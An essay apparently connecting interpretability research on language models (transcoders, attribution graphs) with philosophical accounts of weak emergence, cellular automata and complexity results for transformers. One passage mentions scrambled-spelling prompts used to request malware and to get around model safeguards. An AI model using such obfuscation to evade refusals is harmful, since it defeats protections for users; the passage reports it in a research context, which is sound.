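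Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. But different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, "exactly one" can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test whether a group of neurons carries out a step, researchers copy its activations from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two such algorithms on the same network. Both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

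As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

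These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might be different, though they think anyone who believes this should explain why the problem would go away. The result shows that reproducing a behaviour is not enough to single out how the network produces it, but the outputs are still just as deducible from the neurons. Someone who only wants to predict the output can use any of the 85 circuits. This is less safe in a language model, because two circuits that give the same outputs on the tested prompts may differ on others.

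### Replacing parts of a language model with features

The most direct way to test whether behaviour follows from features is to replace part of a model with learned features and run the result. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer language model. They replaced its MLP blocks with a "cross-layer transcoder", a set of features that each read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained the features to reproduce the original MLP outputs while keeping only a few active at a time, and they left the attention heads unchanged.

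With 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which left out the easiest cases. On average, 88 features were active per token, and the error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 11.5%. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and its error was 21.7%.

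How often the outputs match depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens, but it measured this on prompts from the memory tasks it studied. The two figures therefore do not show that the later method was almost twice as good.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original model's. They run the original on the prompt, measure the difference between each MLP output and the features' approximation of it, and add that difference back in. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which specify how much each token draws on earlier ones. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that input, because the corrections are specific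 to it. The corrected model is useful for tracing how an output came about, but it doesn't let us deduce the output from the features, because we have to run the whole network to get the corrections.

The larger the corrections, or errors, the less the features explain. Researchers draw the computation as a graph of how features, input tokens and errors influence one another and the output, and give it two scores. The completeness score measures the share of influence at each step that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without ending at an error. The replacement score is usually much lower, because the unexplained shares compound along a path. If each step is 90% accounted for, a path of five steps is only 59% accounted for.

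In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both scores on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their method fixes the total number of active features at 360 per token, and the division among layers is learned in training. Earlier methods either gave every layer the same number or controlled the total only indirectly. Over 100 prompts, the average completeness score was 0.902 and the average replacement score 0.617, so more than a third of the influence on the output still began at an error. The features left 27.07% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained. The middle layers were the hardest to explain. When every layer had an equal share of features, more than 40% of the variation remained unexplained in layers 15 to 19.

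Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features lowers the unexplained share by about 11%. If this trend continued, halving the share would take about 76 times as many features. They measured the trend over only a fourfold range, so it may not hold that far.

The average also hides prompts on which the features explain almost nothing. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph above the scrambled words was an error, and they could not trace the source of the refusal. Such prompts are unlike most of the text they trained the features on, but people use them to get around a model's safeguards.

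Keeping the original attention heads also leaves their attention patterns unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows information moving from the first "Sally" to the output, but not the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break down attention. According to Neuronpedia (2026), the research group OpenMOSS has built replacement models with interpretable attention for Qwen3-1.7B. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaced both attention and MLPs in a chess model, and each replacement part explained more than 60% of the variation in the output of the part it replaced.

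Matching a model's activations does not guarantee that the features work in the same way as the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so the features can be used to predict a change's effects fairly well in nearby layers but much less well many layers later.

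It is also unclear whether learned features are better parts than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that features did better on all their measures than neurons with the weaker activations set to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, at first got a similar result with single-layer transcoders. But when they trained a linear correction for the output of the remaining neurons, the model's predictions came closer to the original's than they did with transcoders, even though the neurons still reproduced the activations less accurately. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to make little difference to the output, so leaving 27% of the activations unexplained need not leave 27% of the behaviour unexplained. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that about 100 neurons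 were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

Broad's definition assumes that a system has definite parts to isolate. Sodium is the same element whichever laboratory isolates it, but many of the features that transcoders learn vary from one training run to the next. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of the model Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights. When each transcoder had about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other, and almost half of these also closely matched a single neuron. In smaller transcoders, most of the features that recurred closely matched a single neuron.

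Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was only about 0.3, and the features that matched neurons accounted for nearly all of it. The other features pick up some things that single neurons miss. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. They are unsure how far the original model represents these features.

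## Weak emergence and derivation by simulation

Anyone with unlimited time could deduce a network's output from its weights, architecture and input. Weak emergence concerns whether the deduction has to go step by step through everything the parts do. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposed the notion to explain what researchers mean by "emergence" when they study complex systems with computer models, and Bedau (2002) developed it further.

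### Nominal, weak and strong emergence

Bedau begins with a much looser notion. A property is nominally emergent if wholes can have it but their parts are not the kind of thing that could. Points have no shape, for example, so being a circle is a nominally emergent property of a set of points. This notion covers a great deal. Chalmers notes that even filing cabinets, decks of cards and XOR gates have properties that none of their parts has. (An XOR gate gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, as the small two-input network does.)

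Some nominally emergent properties, which Bedau calls resultant, are easy to derive. For example, if all the points lie at the same distance from a given point, they form a circle. Strongly emergent properties cannot be derived from the parts at all. Weakly emergent properties lie in between, since they can be derived from the parts but not in any simple way.

### The definition

Bedau's account concerns systems he calls locally reducible. In such a system, large things are made entirely of small parts, and their properties consist in the states and arrangement of those parts. Each part changes according to a rule that takes into account its own state and the states of its neighbours. A trained network fits this description if the parts are its units, a unit's neighbours are the units that feed into it, and the layers correspond to moments in time.

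A nominally emergent property of a system S is weakly emergent if and only if it is "derivable from all of S's micro facts but only by simulation". The micro facts are the rule governing the parts, the state and position of every part, anything that enters from outside, and any chance events. For a network, they include the weights, the fixed functions and the input.

Simulating a system means applying the rule to every part, collecting the new states, and repeating, so looking further ahead takes more work. A shortcut derivation, such as a formula for the state at any future time, skips the steps in between. Bedau equates the lack of a shortcut with what the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Bedau's definition of weak emergence also applies to systems that nobody has modelled, because a storm or a traffic jam goes through the steps itself.

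### Spreading Life and the R pentomino

Bedau's main examples are cellular automata on a grid of squares. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. All the cells update at the same time.

In the automaton he calls Spreading Life, a dead cell comes alive if at least one of its neighbours is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell grows into a 3 by 3 square, then a 5 by 5 square, and after t steps a square with sides of 2t + 1 cells. After 1,103 steps, there are 2,207 × 2,207 = 4,870,849 living cells. We can calculate this number without simulating the steps in between, so it is a resultant property.

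The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, has a slightly more complicated rule. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns are still easy to predict. In a 2 by 2 block, every cell has three living neighbours and survives, while no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block never changes. In a column of three, the end cells have one living neighbour each and die. The middle cell survives and the cells to its left and right come alive, which produces a row of three. The next step turns the row back into a column, and the pattern, called a blinker, alternates between the two forever.

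Bedau's standard example of a weakly emergent fact is that the R pentomino eventually stops growing. It starts as a column of three living cells, with one more to the left of the middle and another to the right of the top. Over the first four steps, the number of living cells goes from 5 to 6, 7, 9 and 8. The pattern then spreads irregularly and throws off gliders, which are five-cell patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the R pentomino will grow forever is to run it. After 1,103 steps, it settles into blocks, blinkers and similar patterns that fit into a region of 51 by 109 cells. The gliders outside this region travel on forever, but each still has five cells, so the total number of living cells stops growing.

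### Why a law learned by observation is not a shortcut

In another automaton, 3-3 Life, a cell is alive at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are alive now. Every starting pattern seems to shrink quickly to a few small, stable remnants. After watching some runs, anyone can confidently predict that a new pattern will not grow forever. Bedau still counts this absence of growth as weakly emergent, because people learned the law by watching simulations, much as they learn that rocks break windows. They did not derive it in his sense, which requires "exact and absolutely certain inferences" from the micro facts.

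Much of what people know about trained networks, like the law of 3-3 Life, comes from observing many cases. Someone who has seen a model refuse 10,000 requests for malware may reasonably expect it to refuse the next one, but has not derived that refusal from the weights.

Schmickl's *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) compared learned and derived predictions in the Game of Life. Simple models of the whole grid easily predicted its large-scale behaviour, but only after Schmickl had fitted them to simulation data. A model derived from the cells' behaviour failed badly.

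A short calculation shows how such a model can fail. Suppose each cell is alive with probability p, independently of the others. Under Conway's rule, a cell is then alive at the next step with probability 28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p). For p = 0.37, this probability is also 0.37, so by this formula a grid that starts 37% alive should stay 37% alive. Real grids thin out to about 3%. The formula fails because it assumes that cells are independent, but the rule soon makes the states of neighbouring cells depend on one another. Despite the title of Schmickl's paper, this kind of failure is not strong emergence in Chalmers's sense, because applying the rule to every cell does give the right answer.

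### Chalmers's weaker sense

Chalmers calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are unexpected given the principles that govern the low level. In a 1990 note, he calls emergence "a psychological property" because it depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce.

The two definitions give different results for the glider. Chalmers gives it as an example of weak emergence, which is reasonable on his definition because movement is not part of Conway's rule. But after four steps, the glider has its original shape again, one cell further along the diagonal, so a lone glider will be a million cells further along after four million steps. Working this out takes only four steps of simulation and a division, so the glider's distant position is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Conversely, an experienced observer fully expects the pattern in 3-3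 Life to shrink, yet Bedau counts the result as weakly emergent.

If a language model has an ability that its makers did not expect, Chalmers would call the ability weakly emergent. Bedau would call it weakly emergent only if it cannot be derived without simulating the model, whether or not its makers expected it.

### Shortcuts that nobody has found

Bedau's definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has discovered them. If someone found a formula for the fate of the R pentomino, the discovery would show that this fate had never been weakly emergent. The speed of a derivation doesn't matter either. Bedau imagines a calculator that never makes a mistake and works many orders of magnitude faster than any human. Its answer might seem instant, but it would still have gone through the 1,103 steps.

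Weak emergence is hard to establish because claiming it means claiming that no shortcut can replace the simulation. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that the R pentomino requires simulation. He points out that patterns in the Game of Life can form a general-purpose computer, so, because of the halting problem, no single method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will settle down. A particular pattern could still have a shortcut. Bedau replies that a claim of weak emergence can have strong empirical support without a proof. For the R pentomino, the support is presumably that people have studied it for decades and still have to run it, but few trained networks have received that kind of attention.

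Bedau also allows for degrees of weak emergence. In the central case, the derivation requires a simulation that people can carry out. Emergence is weaker if a shortcut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice. It is stronger if the necessary simulation is infinite or too long to complete. Bedau extends the term to laws that nobody can derive without simulations from many starting conditions. The claim that a model never gives a particular answer to a 1,000-token prompt would be an extreme example, if the only way to establish it were to run every such prompt.

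### What counts as a simulation

The definition depends on a clear difference between simulating a system and deriving its behaviour in some other way, and critics have questioned whether there is one. One reason is that what counts as a part is to some extent a matter of choice. A cell is a whole to someone who studies its molecules and a part to someone who studies the organism. In a neural network, the units are the obvious parts, but one could also treat each layer as a single part with a complicated rule, or the entire network as one part that turns an input into an output in a single step.

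The steps of a simulation can also be a choice. The rules of the Game of Life define its steps, but air moves continuously, so whoever builds a weather model has to choose how much time each step covers, such as one minute.

Bedau accepts that weak emergence is relative to a choice of levels, but thinks the right choice is usually obvious. In his experience, a property being weakly emergent relative to one set of parts and not another is only an abstract possibility. The possibility deserves more serious attention for neural networks, because researchers disagree about which parts to start from, and the choice can change the length of the derivation, as it does for the small network's feature and its weights.

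Even the R pentomino run uses some reasoning besides simulation. The grid is infinite, so nobody can update every cell, and people leave out the empty regions because a dead cell with only dead neighbours stays dead. The run alone also cannot show that growth has stopped for good. At step 1,103, one has to reason that blocks never change, that blinkers repeat and that the departing gliders will never hit anything. If a derivation "by simulation" had to update every cell and use no other reasoning, neither the end of growth nor any other claim about all future steps would be weakly emergent.

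A defender can say that the definition requires only that every derivation include some simulation. On this reading, the 1,103 steps are indispensable even if other reasoning completes the derivation. But then someone has to specify how much simulation is enough, because the glider's position is also derived by simulating four steps and then reasoning from the result.

Bedau can exclude derivations that avoid simulation only by assuming a result that must itself be derived. For example, one could argue that growth stops on any grid that starts with an R pentomino, that this grid starts with one, and that its growth therefore stops. The argument is valid and contains no simulation, but its first premise is not one of the micro facts, so someone would have to derive it before using it. For the same reason, a stored list of a network's past answers does not count as a shortcut.

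### Measures of simulation and incompressible explanations

The philosopher Paul Hovda avoids needing a sharp line by measuring how much simulation a derivation requires. On a simple measure of this kind, the glider's position might score 4, and the end of the R pentomino's growth might score 1,103. Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, calls Hovda's definition of amounts of weak emergence the most precise formal one he knows, but does not commit to any measure.

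In the same paper, Bedau defines a property as weakly emergent if its explanation from the parts is incompressible, so that one has to trace the causes from part to part, which he calls "crawling the causal web". He no longer ties the definition to a strict notion of derivation and accepts an informal notion of explanation.

Bedau aims in part to answer the charge that weak emergence exists only in the mind. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that Wilson has similarly objected that the definition, because it relies on what cannot be derived, seems to describe the limits of knowledge rather than the system. Bedau answers that the complicated pattern of causes exists whether or not anyone tries to explain it. There is also a good defense of his earlier definition, since whether a calculation has a much shorter equivalent is a mathematical fact, like whether a large number is prime.

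In *Emergence Made Ontological?*, Huneman (2008) argues that weak emergence is objective, using a result by the computer scientists Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. They studied groups of simple machines that all receive the same signal, 0 or 1, at each step. The signal depends on how many machines are in each state. If the rule for the signal treats all states alike, a fast method can predict the machines' states at any later time. If the rule singles out particular states, prediction is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

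"Fast" here means fast relative to the length of the question. Writing "step 1,000,000,000" takes only ten digits, but simulating that far takes a billion steps. Computer scientists generally assume that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast general solution, and if so, the difference between the two kinds of rule does not depend on anyone's intelligence. The result supports Bedau's view that some systems lack a general shortcut. But like the halting problem, it concerns a method that would work for a whole class of cases, and it does not show that any particular run lacks a shortcut.

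Huneman also holds that emergence belongs to processes rather than properties. Take a row of alternating black and white cells that all switch colour at every step. The row at step n depends only on whether n is odd or even. A simulation of people who imitate their neighbours can end in the same blinking pattern, and Huneman counts the pattern as emergent there if no shortcut predicts it. The small network's three-step cycle is like the simple row, since its state after a billion steps is the same as its state after one.

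A process without a shortcut may also produce nothing but noise, which few people would call emergent. Huneman therefore adds filters that pick out regular regions in an automaton's history and the boundaries between them. The account needs a similar addition for neural networks. There may be no shortcut to the outputs of a network with random weights either, so the lack of one cannot distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has not.

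Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that a computationally irreducible process can still be predictable, because irreducibility rules out only predictions of the highest precision. For example, the R pentomino starts inside a 3 by 3 square, and patterns in Life cannot spread by more than one cell per step in any direction, so after ten steps it must fit inside a 23 by 23 square. We can deduce this with certainty without a simulation, even if we can find the arrangement of the cells inside the square only by running the rule. Weak emergence should therefore be assessed for a particular fact about a network, at a particular level of detail, rather than for the network as a whole.

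### Who has called neural networks weakly emergent

Bedau lists connectionist modelling, the study of neural networks, among the sciences in which weak emergence is common. But his worked examples are cellular automata and a model of evolution, and he does not show that any particular network lacks a shortcut. *Phenomenal emergence* contrasts the emergence one might attribute to connectionist networks with the kind one should attribute to consciousness.

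In his 1990 note, Chalmers suggests that emergence occurs when simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting behaviour. He counts connectionist networks as emergent because people design them only at a low level. He excludes programs in COBOL, a language for business software, because the programmer has put the complexity in. This reasoning is less convincing for today's large networks. Their units are simple, but billions of trained weights do not combine them in a simple way, even though no programmer chose the weights.

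Daria Kim's *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), which discusses how the law should treat AI, makes the most explicit argument. A single artificial neuron cannot make the predictions that a trained network makes, just as a single brick does not provide shelter. Yet the network's numbers and the rules for combining them completely determine its capacity to predict, with no new higher-level power involved. Kim concludes that this capacity is weakly emergent, and that attributing human-like agency to a network is as bizarre as personifying the growth of a crystal.

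This argument shows that the capacity is nominally emergent and gives a reason to deny that it is strongly emergent. Bedau's definition of weak emergence requires more, because resultant properties are also nominally but not strongly emergent. By Daria Kim's standard, even the small network's ability to detect when exactly one input is on is weakly emergent. Chalmers, by contrast, considers the properties of an XOR gate an obvious consequence of its parts.

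To show that a network's output is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, one would have to show that it has no derivation much shorter than a forward pass. In the Game of Life, the simulation gets longer the further ahead one looks, so there is no limit to how much work a formula might save. But a forward pass through a 36-layer model always has 36 layers, which limits how much work a shortcut to a single output could save. Generating a thousand-token text is much more like simulating the R pentomino, because it takes about a thousand forward passes, each of which depends on the tokens chosen before.

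## Shortcuts to a single output and to a long run

A forward pass can look like a formula or like a simulation. The output of the two-input network is

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

and one could write a 36-layer language model in the same way, as a single enormous expression in which the formula for each layer contains the formula for the layer before it. Bedau contrasts simulation with closed formulas of this kind. But to get a number out of the expression, one has to work out the innermost brackets first, then the ones around them, and so on, which means computing every layer in order.

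Bedau's test is uninformative about single outputs, whether or not evaluating the expression counts as simulation. If it doesn't count, no output of a network with a fixed number of layers is weakly emergent, because every output has a formula. If it does, almost every output is weakly emergent. For example, the small network returns 1 for (1, 0) after a few additions and multiplications, and there is hardly any quicker way to get that 1 from the weights, so it would be as weakly emergent as anything a language model writes.

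A shortcut to the same output can be judged by how much it reduces the total arithmetic or the number of steps that must happen in sequence. A transformer with 8 billion weights does roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions per token, but many of these can happen at once. A neuron with 4,096 inputs can do all its multiplications together and then add the results in pairs, which takes 12 rounds instead of 4,095 successive additions. With enough processors, a whole forward pass might take only a few thousand sequential steps.

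Some networks have exact shortcuts. Layers with no non-linear function between them can be merged into one, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes. For 36 layers with a million weights each, this would cut 36 million multiplications to one million. ReLU prevents this merger, but for any input, each ReLU neuron either passes on its sum or outputs 0. Once we know which neurons do which, the rest of the calculation is linear. In the small network, y is x1 + x2 when that sum is at most 1, and 2 − x1 − x2 when it is larger. A network with 1,000 ReLU neurons could have up to 2 to the power of 1,000 such cases, and the usual way to find out which one applies is to run the network.

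### Wolfram's minimal models

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no computation can reach its outcome with substantially less work than the process itself. Finding the state of such a system after a million steps takes about as much work as running it for a million steps. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld call this definition "somewhat loose". It is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer, and Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems can have some "superficial" shortcuts, which nobody has clearly separated from real ones.

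In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applied the idea to neural networks by training systems simple enough to draw. He began with an ordinary network of about 100 weights that learned a function with a few jumps. A sparser network, with at most two inputs per neuron, could learn the same function.

Wolfram then replaced the neurons with cells that are either black or white. In an elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a row, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Normally every cell follows the same rule. In what Wolfram calls a rule array, each cell at each step can follow either of two rules, such as rule 4 and rule 146, and these choices correspond to a network's weights.

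To train a rule array, Wolfram changed one choice at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse. One goal was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Different runs found different solutions, most of them with complicated patterns and no visible plan. A person can solve the problem by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the random changes usually missed this solution. After 50,000 random changes, another array learned to approximate the function from the first experiment, again without any mechanism that Wolfram could identify.

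Wolfram concludes that training finds a complicated computation that "just happens to achieve the right results", rather than building a mechanism. We can trace every step, but he thinks we should not expect a general explanation of why the steps lead to the right answer. He also thinks a system restricted to understandable computations would lose much of its power. He allows that every irreducible system contains some "pockets" of reducibility, though these may not concern anything we care about.

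The experiments support the claim that training can find solutions without a readable plan, but they do not show that the solutions are irreducible. Wolfram infers irreducibility largely from how complicated the patterns look, though a complicated-looking pattern can still have a shortcut nobody has noticed.

His own results also suggest that being hard to understand is different from being irreducible. He built some arrays by hand to compute functions of three on-or-off inputs. These were easier to follow than the arrays that training found but considerably larger, so the trained arrays were a shortcut that needed less computation. Each function also has only eight possible input combinations, so an eight-line table can list the array's output for every case, however obscure its workings.

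*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) gives a different reason to expect irreducibility in trained systems. If a computation with fewer steps could do the same job, a learning system would probably have adopted it. For example, a system trained to predict the currents in a network of resistors would learn something like Ohm's law instead of tracking electrons. This is a good reason to expect training to avoid very wasteful methods, but standard training rewards accurate outputs without penalising extra arithmetic. Engineers choose the size of the network in advance, and an ordinary forward pass uses all its layers even for a very easy question.

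### Cheaper copies

Engineers routinely compress trained networks by deleting weights that matter little (pruning), storing the weights with fewer digits, or training a smaller network to imitate a larger one (distillation). The compressed networks often give nearly the same outputs with much less computation. Wolfram similarly found that his ordinary network still worked when he restricted its weights to coarse steps. Large networks therefore often do more arithmetic than their outputs require, at least if small errors are acceptable.

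Most of these copies do not provide derivations in Bedau's sense, which have to be exact and certain. If a distilled model agrees with the original on 99% of test prompts, we still have to run the original to know whether they agree on the next one. We know about their agreement from observation, just as people learned the law of 3-3 Life by watching it run.

Sometimes, though, an approximate calculation is enough to determine the exact output. Suppose a model picks the token with the highest score, and a low-precision copy gives "Paris" a score of 5 and every other token at most 3. If someone has proved that rounding changes each score by no more than 0.5, then in the original "Paris" scores at least 4.5 and every other token at most 3.5. The original must therefore also pick "Paris", and we have deduced this with less arithmetic. Proving a small enough limit on the error is difficult because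 the worst possible error usually grows from layer to layer.

### Coarser descriptions

Another kind of shortcut predicts less detail but is still certain. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, divided the cells of an automaton into groups and replaced each group with a single coarse cell. They looked for cases where the coarse cells follow an exact rule, so that running the original automaton and then grouping its cells gives the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the coarse rule.

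One success was rule 146, which Wolfram also used in his rule arrays. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if exactly one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and counted a group as black only if all three cells were black. The groups follow rule 128, under which a cell becomes black only if it and both its neighbours are black.

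Rule 128 is easy to predict. Suppose a row is white except for a block of 3,000 black cells that exactly fills 1,000 groups of three. The block loses one group at each end per coarse step, so it is gone after 500 coarse steps. Each coarse step stands for three steps of rule 146. So without running rule 146 or knowing where its remaining black cells are, we can deduce that no group of three will be entirely black after 1,500 steps.

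Israeli and Goldenfeld found exact coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary automata, and did not know whether they failed on the other 16 because of limited computing power or for a deeper reason. The result is less conclusive about irreducibility than these numbers suggest, because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, and the only elementary automaton for which they knew of a proof was rule 110, which can carry out any computation. The predictable description they found for rule 110 is trivial, because it records only where the sequence white, black, white, black, white occurs. Rule 110 never produces this sequence, so the description is always blank after the start.

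They also constructed an irreducible automaton with a less trivial coarse description. Each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. Anyone who ignores the letters can predict the digits. This proves that an irreducible system can have interesting predictable features, but the example works only because the digits don't depend on the letters.

The equivalent for a neural network would be a coarse description of each layer that is enough to calculate the coarse description of the next. This is harder to find than in an automaton, where every cell follows the same rule and the same way of grouping cells works everywhere. Learned features are an attempt at something similar, but what they leave out often affects later layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that predictions based on their features became much less accurate over many layers.

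### What complexity theory has proved

For a single input, a program that just prints the right answer always uses the least computation. Complexity theorists avoid this problem by asking how the computation a method needs grows over a family of inputs.

Evaluating a circuit of a million logic gates, such as AND and OR gates, takes about a million operations, but it is harder to say how many must come one after another. Evaluating such circuits in general is P-complete. This means that if parallel computers could always do it in very few successive steps, they could do the same for every problem in PTIME, the class of problems with reasonably fast solutions. Most computer scientists doubt this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. The same applies to neural networks of any depth, because neurons can act as logic gates. For example, h2 in the small network is an AND gate.

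A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input, which limits what one forward pass can do. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), standard transformers that answer in one pass can solve only problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve if they may also use majority gates, which output the most common value among their inputs. The result assumes that the number of digits used in the transformer's calculations grows slowly with the length of the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to far more digits than any practical computer would use.

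*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) connects this limit to the design of transformers. With enough processors, a computer can solve any TC0 problem in a fixed number of successive steps, and transformers are practical to train at a huge scale partly because much of their computation can run in parallel. The output of one forward pass therefore never depends on a very long chain of successive steps. We can't infer from this whether a particular 36-layer model could produce the same output with 20 layers, or with half the arithmetic.

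Some tasks seem to need longer chains. Suppose a prompt describes two paths through numbered points in scrambled order, such as "7 leads to 3" and "3 leads to 12", and asks where the path containing point 7 ends. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot always answer immediately, provided that the class TC0 differs from NC1, which contains it. Most experts expect the two classes to differ, but no one has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta list even whether TC0 equals PTIME as an open question.

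A model can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. For example, it could write down each point in the chain before giving the last one. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can solve exactly the problems in PTIME if the number of written tokens may grow as any fixed power of the input length.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves that some of these long runs cannot be replaced by much shorter ones. Transformers that may write n to the power of 1.1 tokens, where n is the length of the input, can solve problems that no transformer can solve with a number of tokens proportional to n. The same is true for any other exponent above 1. The proof starts from a 1960s theorem that idealised computers called Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time. Turing machines and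 transformers can simulate each other, but so inefficiently that the simulations alone prove only that n to the power of 9 steps are better than n. Le and colleagues narrowed this gap by adding dummy symbols to the inputs.

Of these results, this theorem comes closest to establishing irreducibility for transformers. It also rules out shortcuts on a Turing machine, because a transformer can simulate any Turing machine with about as many tokens as the machine takes steps. But the theorem applies to idealised transformers that must answer correctly for inputs of every length, and it doesn't show that any particular trained network is irreducible.

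### A model with unlimited memory

A transformer with no limit on the length of its text can in theory compute anything a computer can. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time. A fixed table of rules determines what the head writes and whether it then moves left or right. A transformer cannot erase text, so it simulates the machine by writing out the history of its steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how the transformer can recover the symbol under the head. It adds up the past moves to find where the head is, finds the last time the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

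This construction needs more digits of precision as the history grows, because the transformer must distinguish more positions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) quotes an earlier proof's caveat that "Transformers with fixed precision are not Turing complete", meaning they cannot simulate every Turing machine.

*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) avoids this difficulty by letting only the text outside the model grow. It uses a system that reads the first two symbols of a string, appends one or two symbols according to a rule, and moves forward by one symbol. With the right 1,857 rules, this system can run any program. The paper reports a prompt that makes a trained Llama 4 model apply all of these rules correctly, without random sampling. The model reads only the prompt and two symbols at a time,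 so it needs no extra precision, and the string serves as unlimited memory.

No general method can decide, for every such run, whether it will stop. Suppose a program D could determine whether any given program stops on any given input. Someone could then write a program C that reads the text of a program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own text. C loops forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When C is given its own text, D's output is wrong, so D cannot exist. Because the Llama run can simulate any program, a method that predicted whether the run stops for every starting string would also give us D.

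In their longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld treat "irreducible" and "undecidable" as interchangeable. By that standard, Lewandowski and colleagues have proved that a trained network is irreducible when it runs in this way. But the proof also provides a large shortcut to each step. After 1,857 tests, we can replace the model with a table of rules. We may still have to go through all the steps of a long run, but each step takes one look-up instead of one or more forward passes through a very large model.

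The result is also weak evidence of what training produced. Lewandowski and colleagues obtained the same 1,857 rules from networks with random weights by training only a code that translated symbols into network inputs and network outputs back into symbols. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but is not the source of its ability to perform universal computation.

### The halting problem and strong emergence

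Even when a model's long-run behavior is undecidable, its state after any given number of steps still follows from the rules, so undecidability is not the failure of deduction that strong emergence requires. If a run stops, simulating it for long enough will show this. The only facts we might be unable to deduce are that certain runs never stop, and a being that could survey infinitely many steps could deduce those too. On Bedau's scale, undecidability is a strong degree of weak emergence.

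Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025), in *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, try to derive strong emergence from the halting problem in another way. They assume that the universe works like a computer that can take only a finite number of steps before it ends. Some programs would take more steps than that to stop, so nobody inside the universe could run them long enough to see them stop. But someone might still be able to check that they stop without running them.

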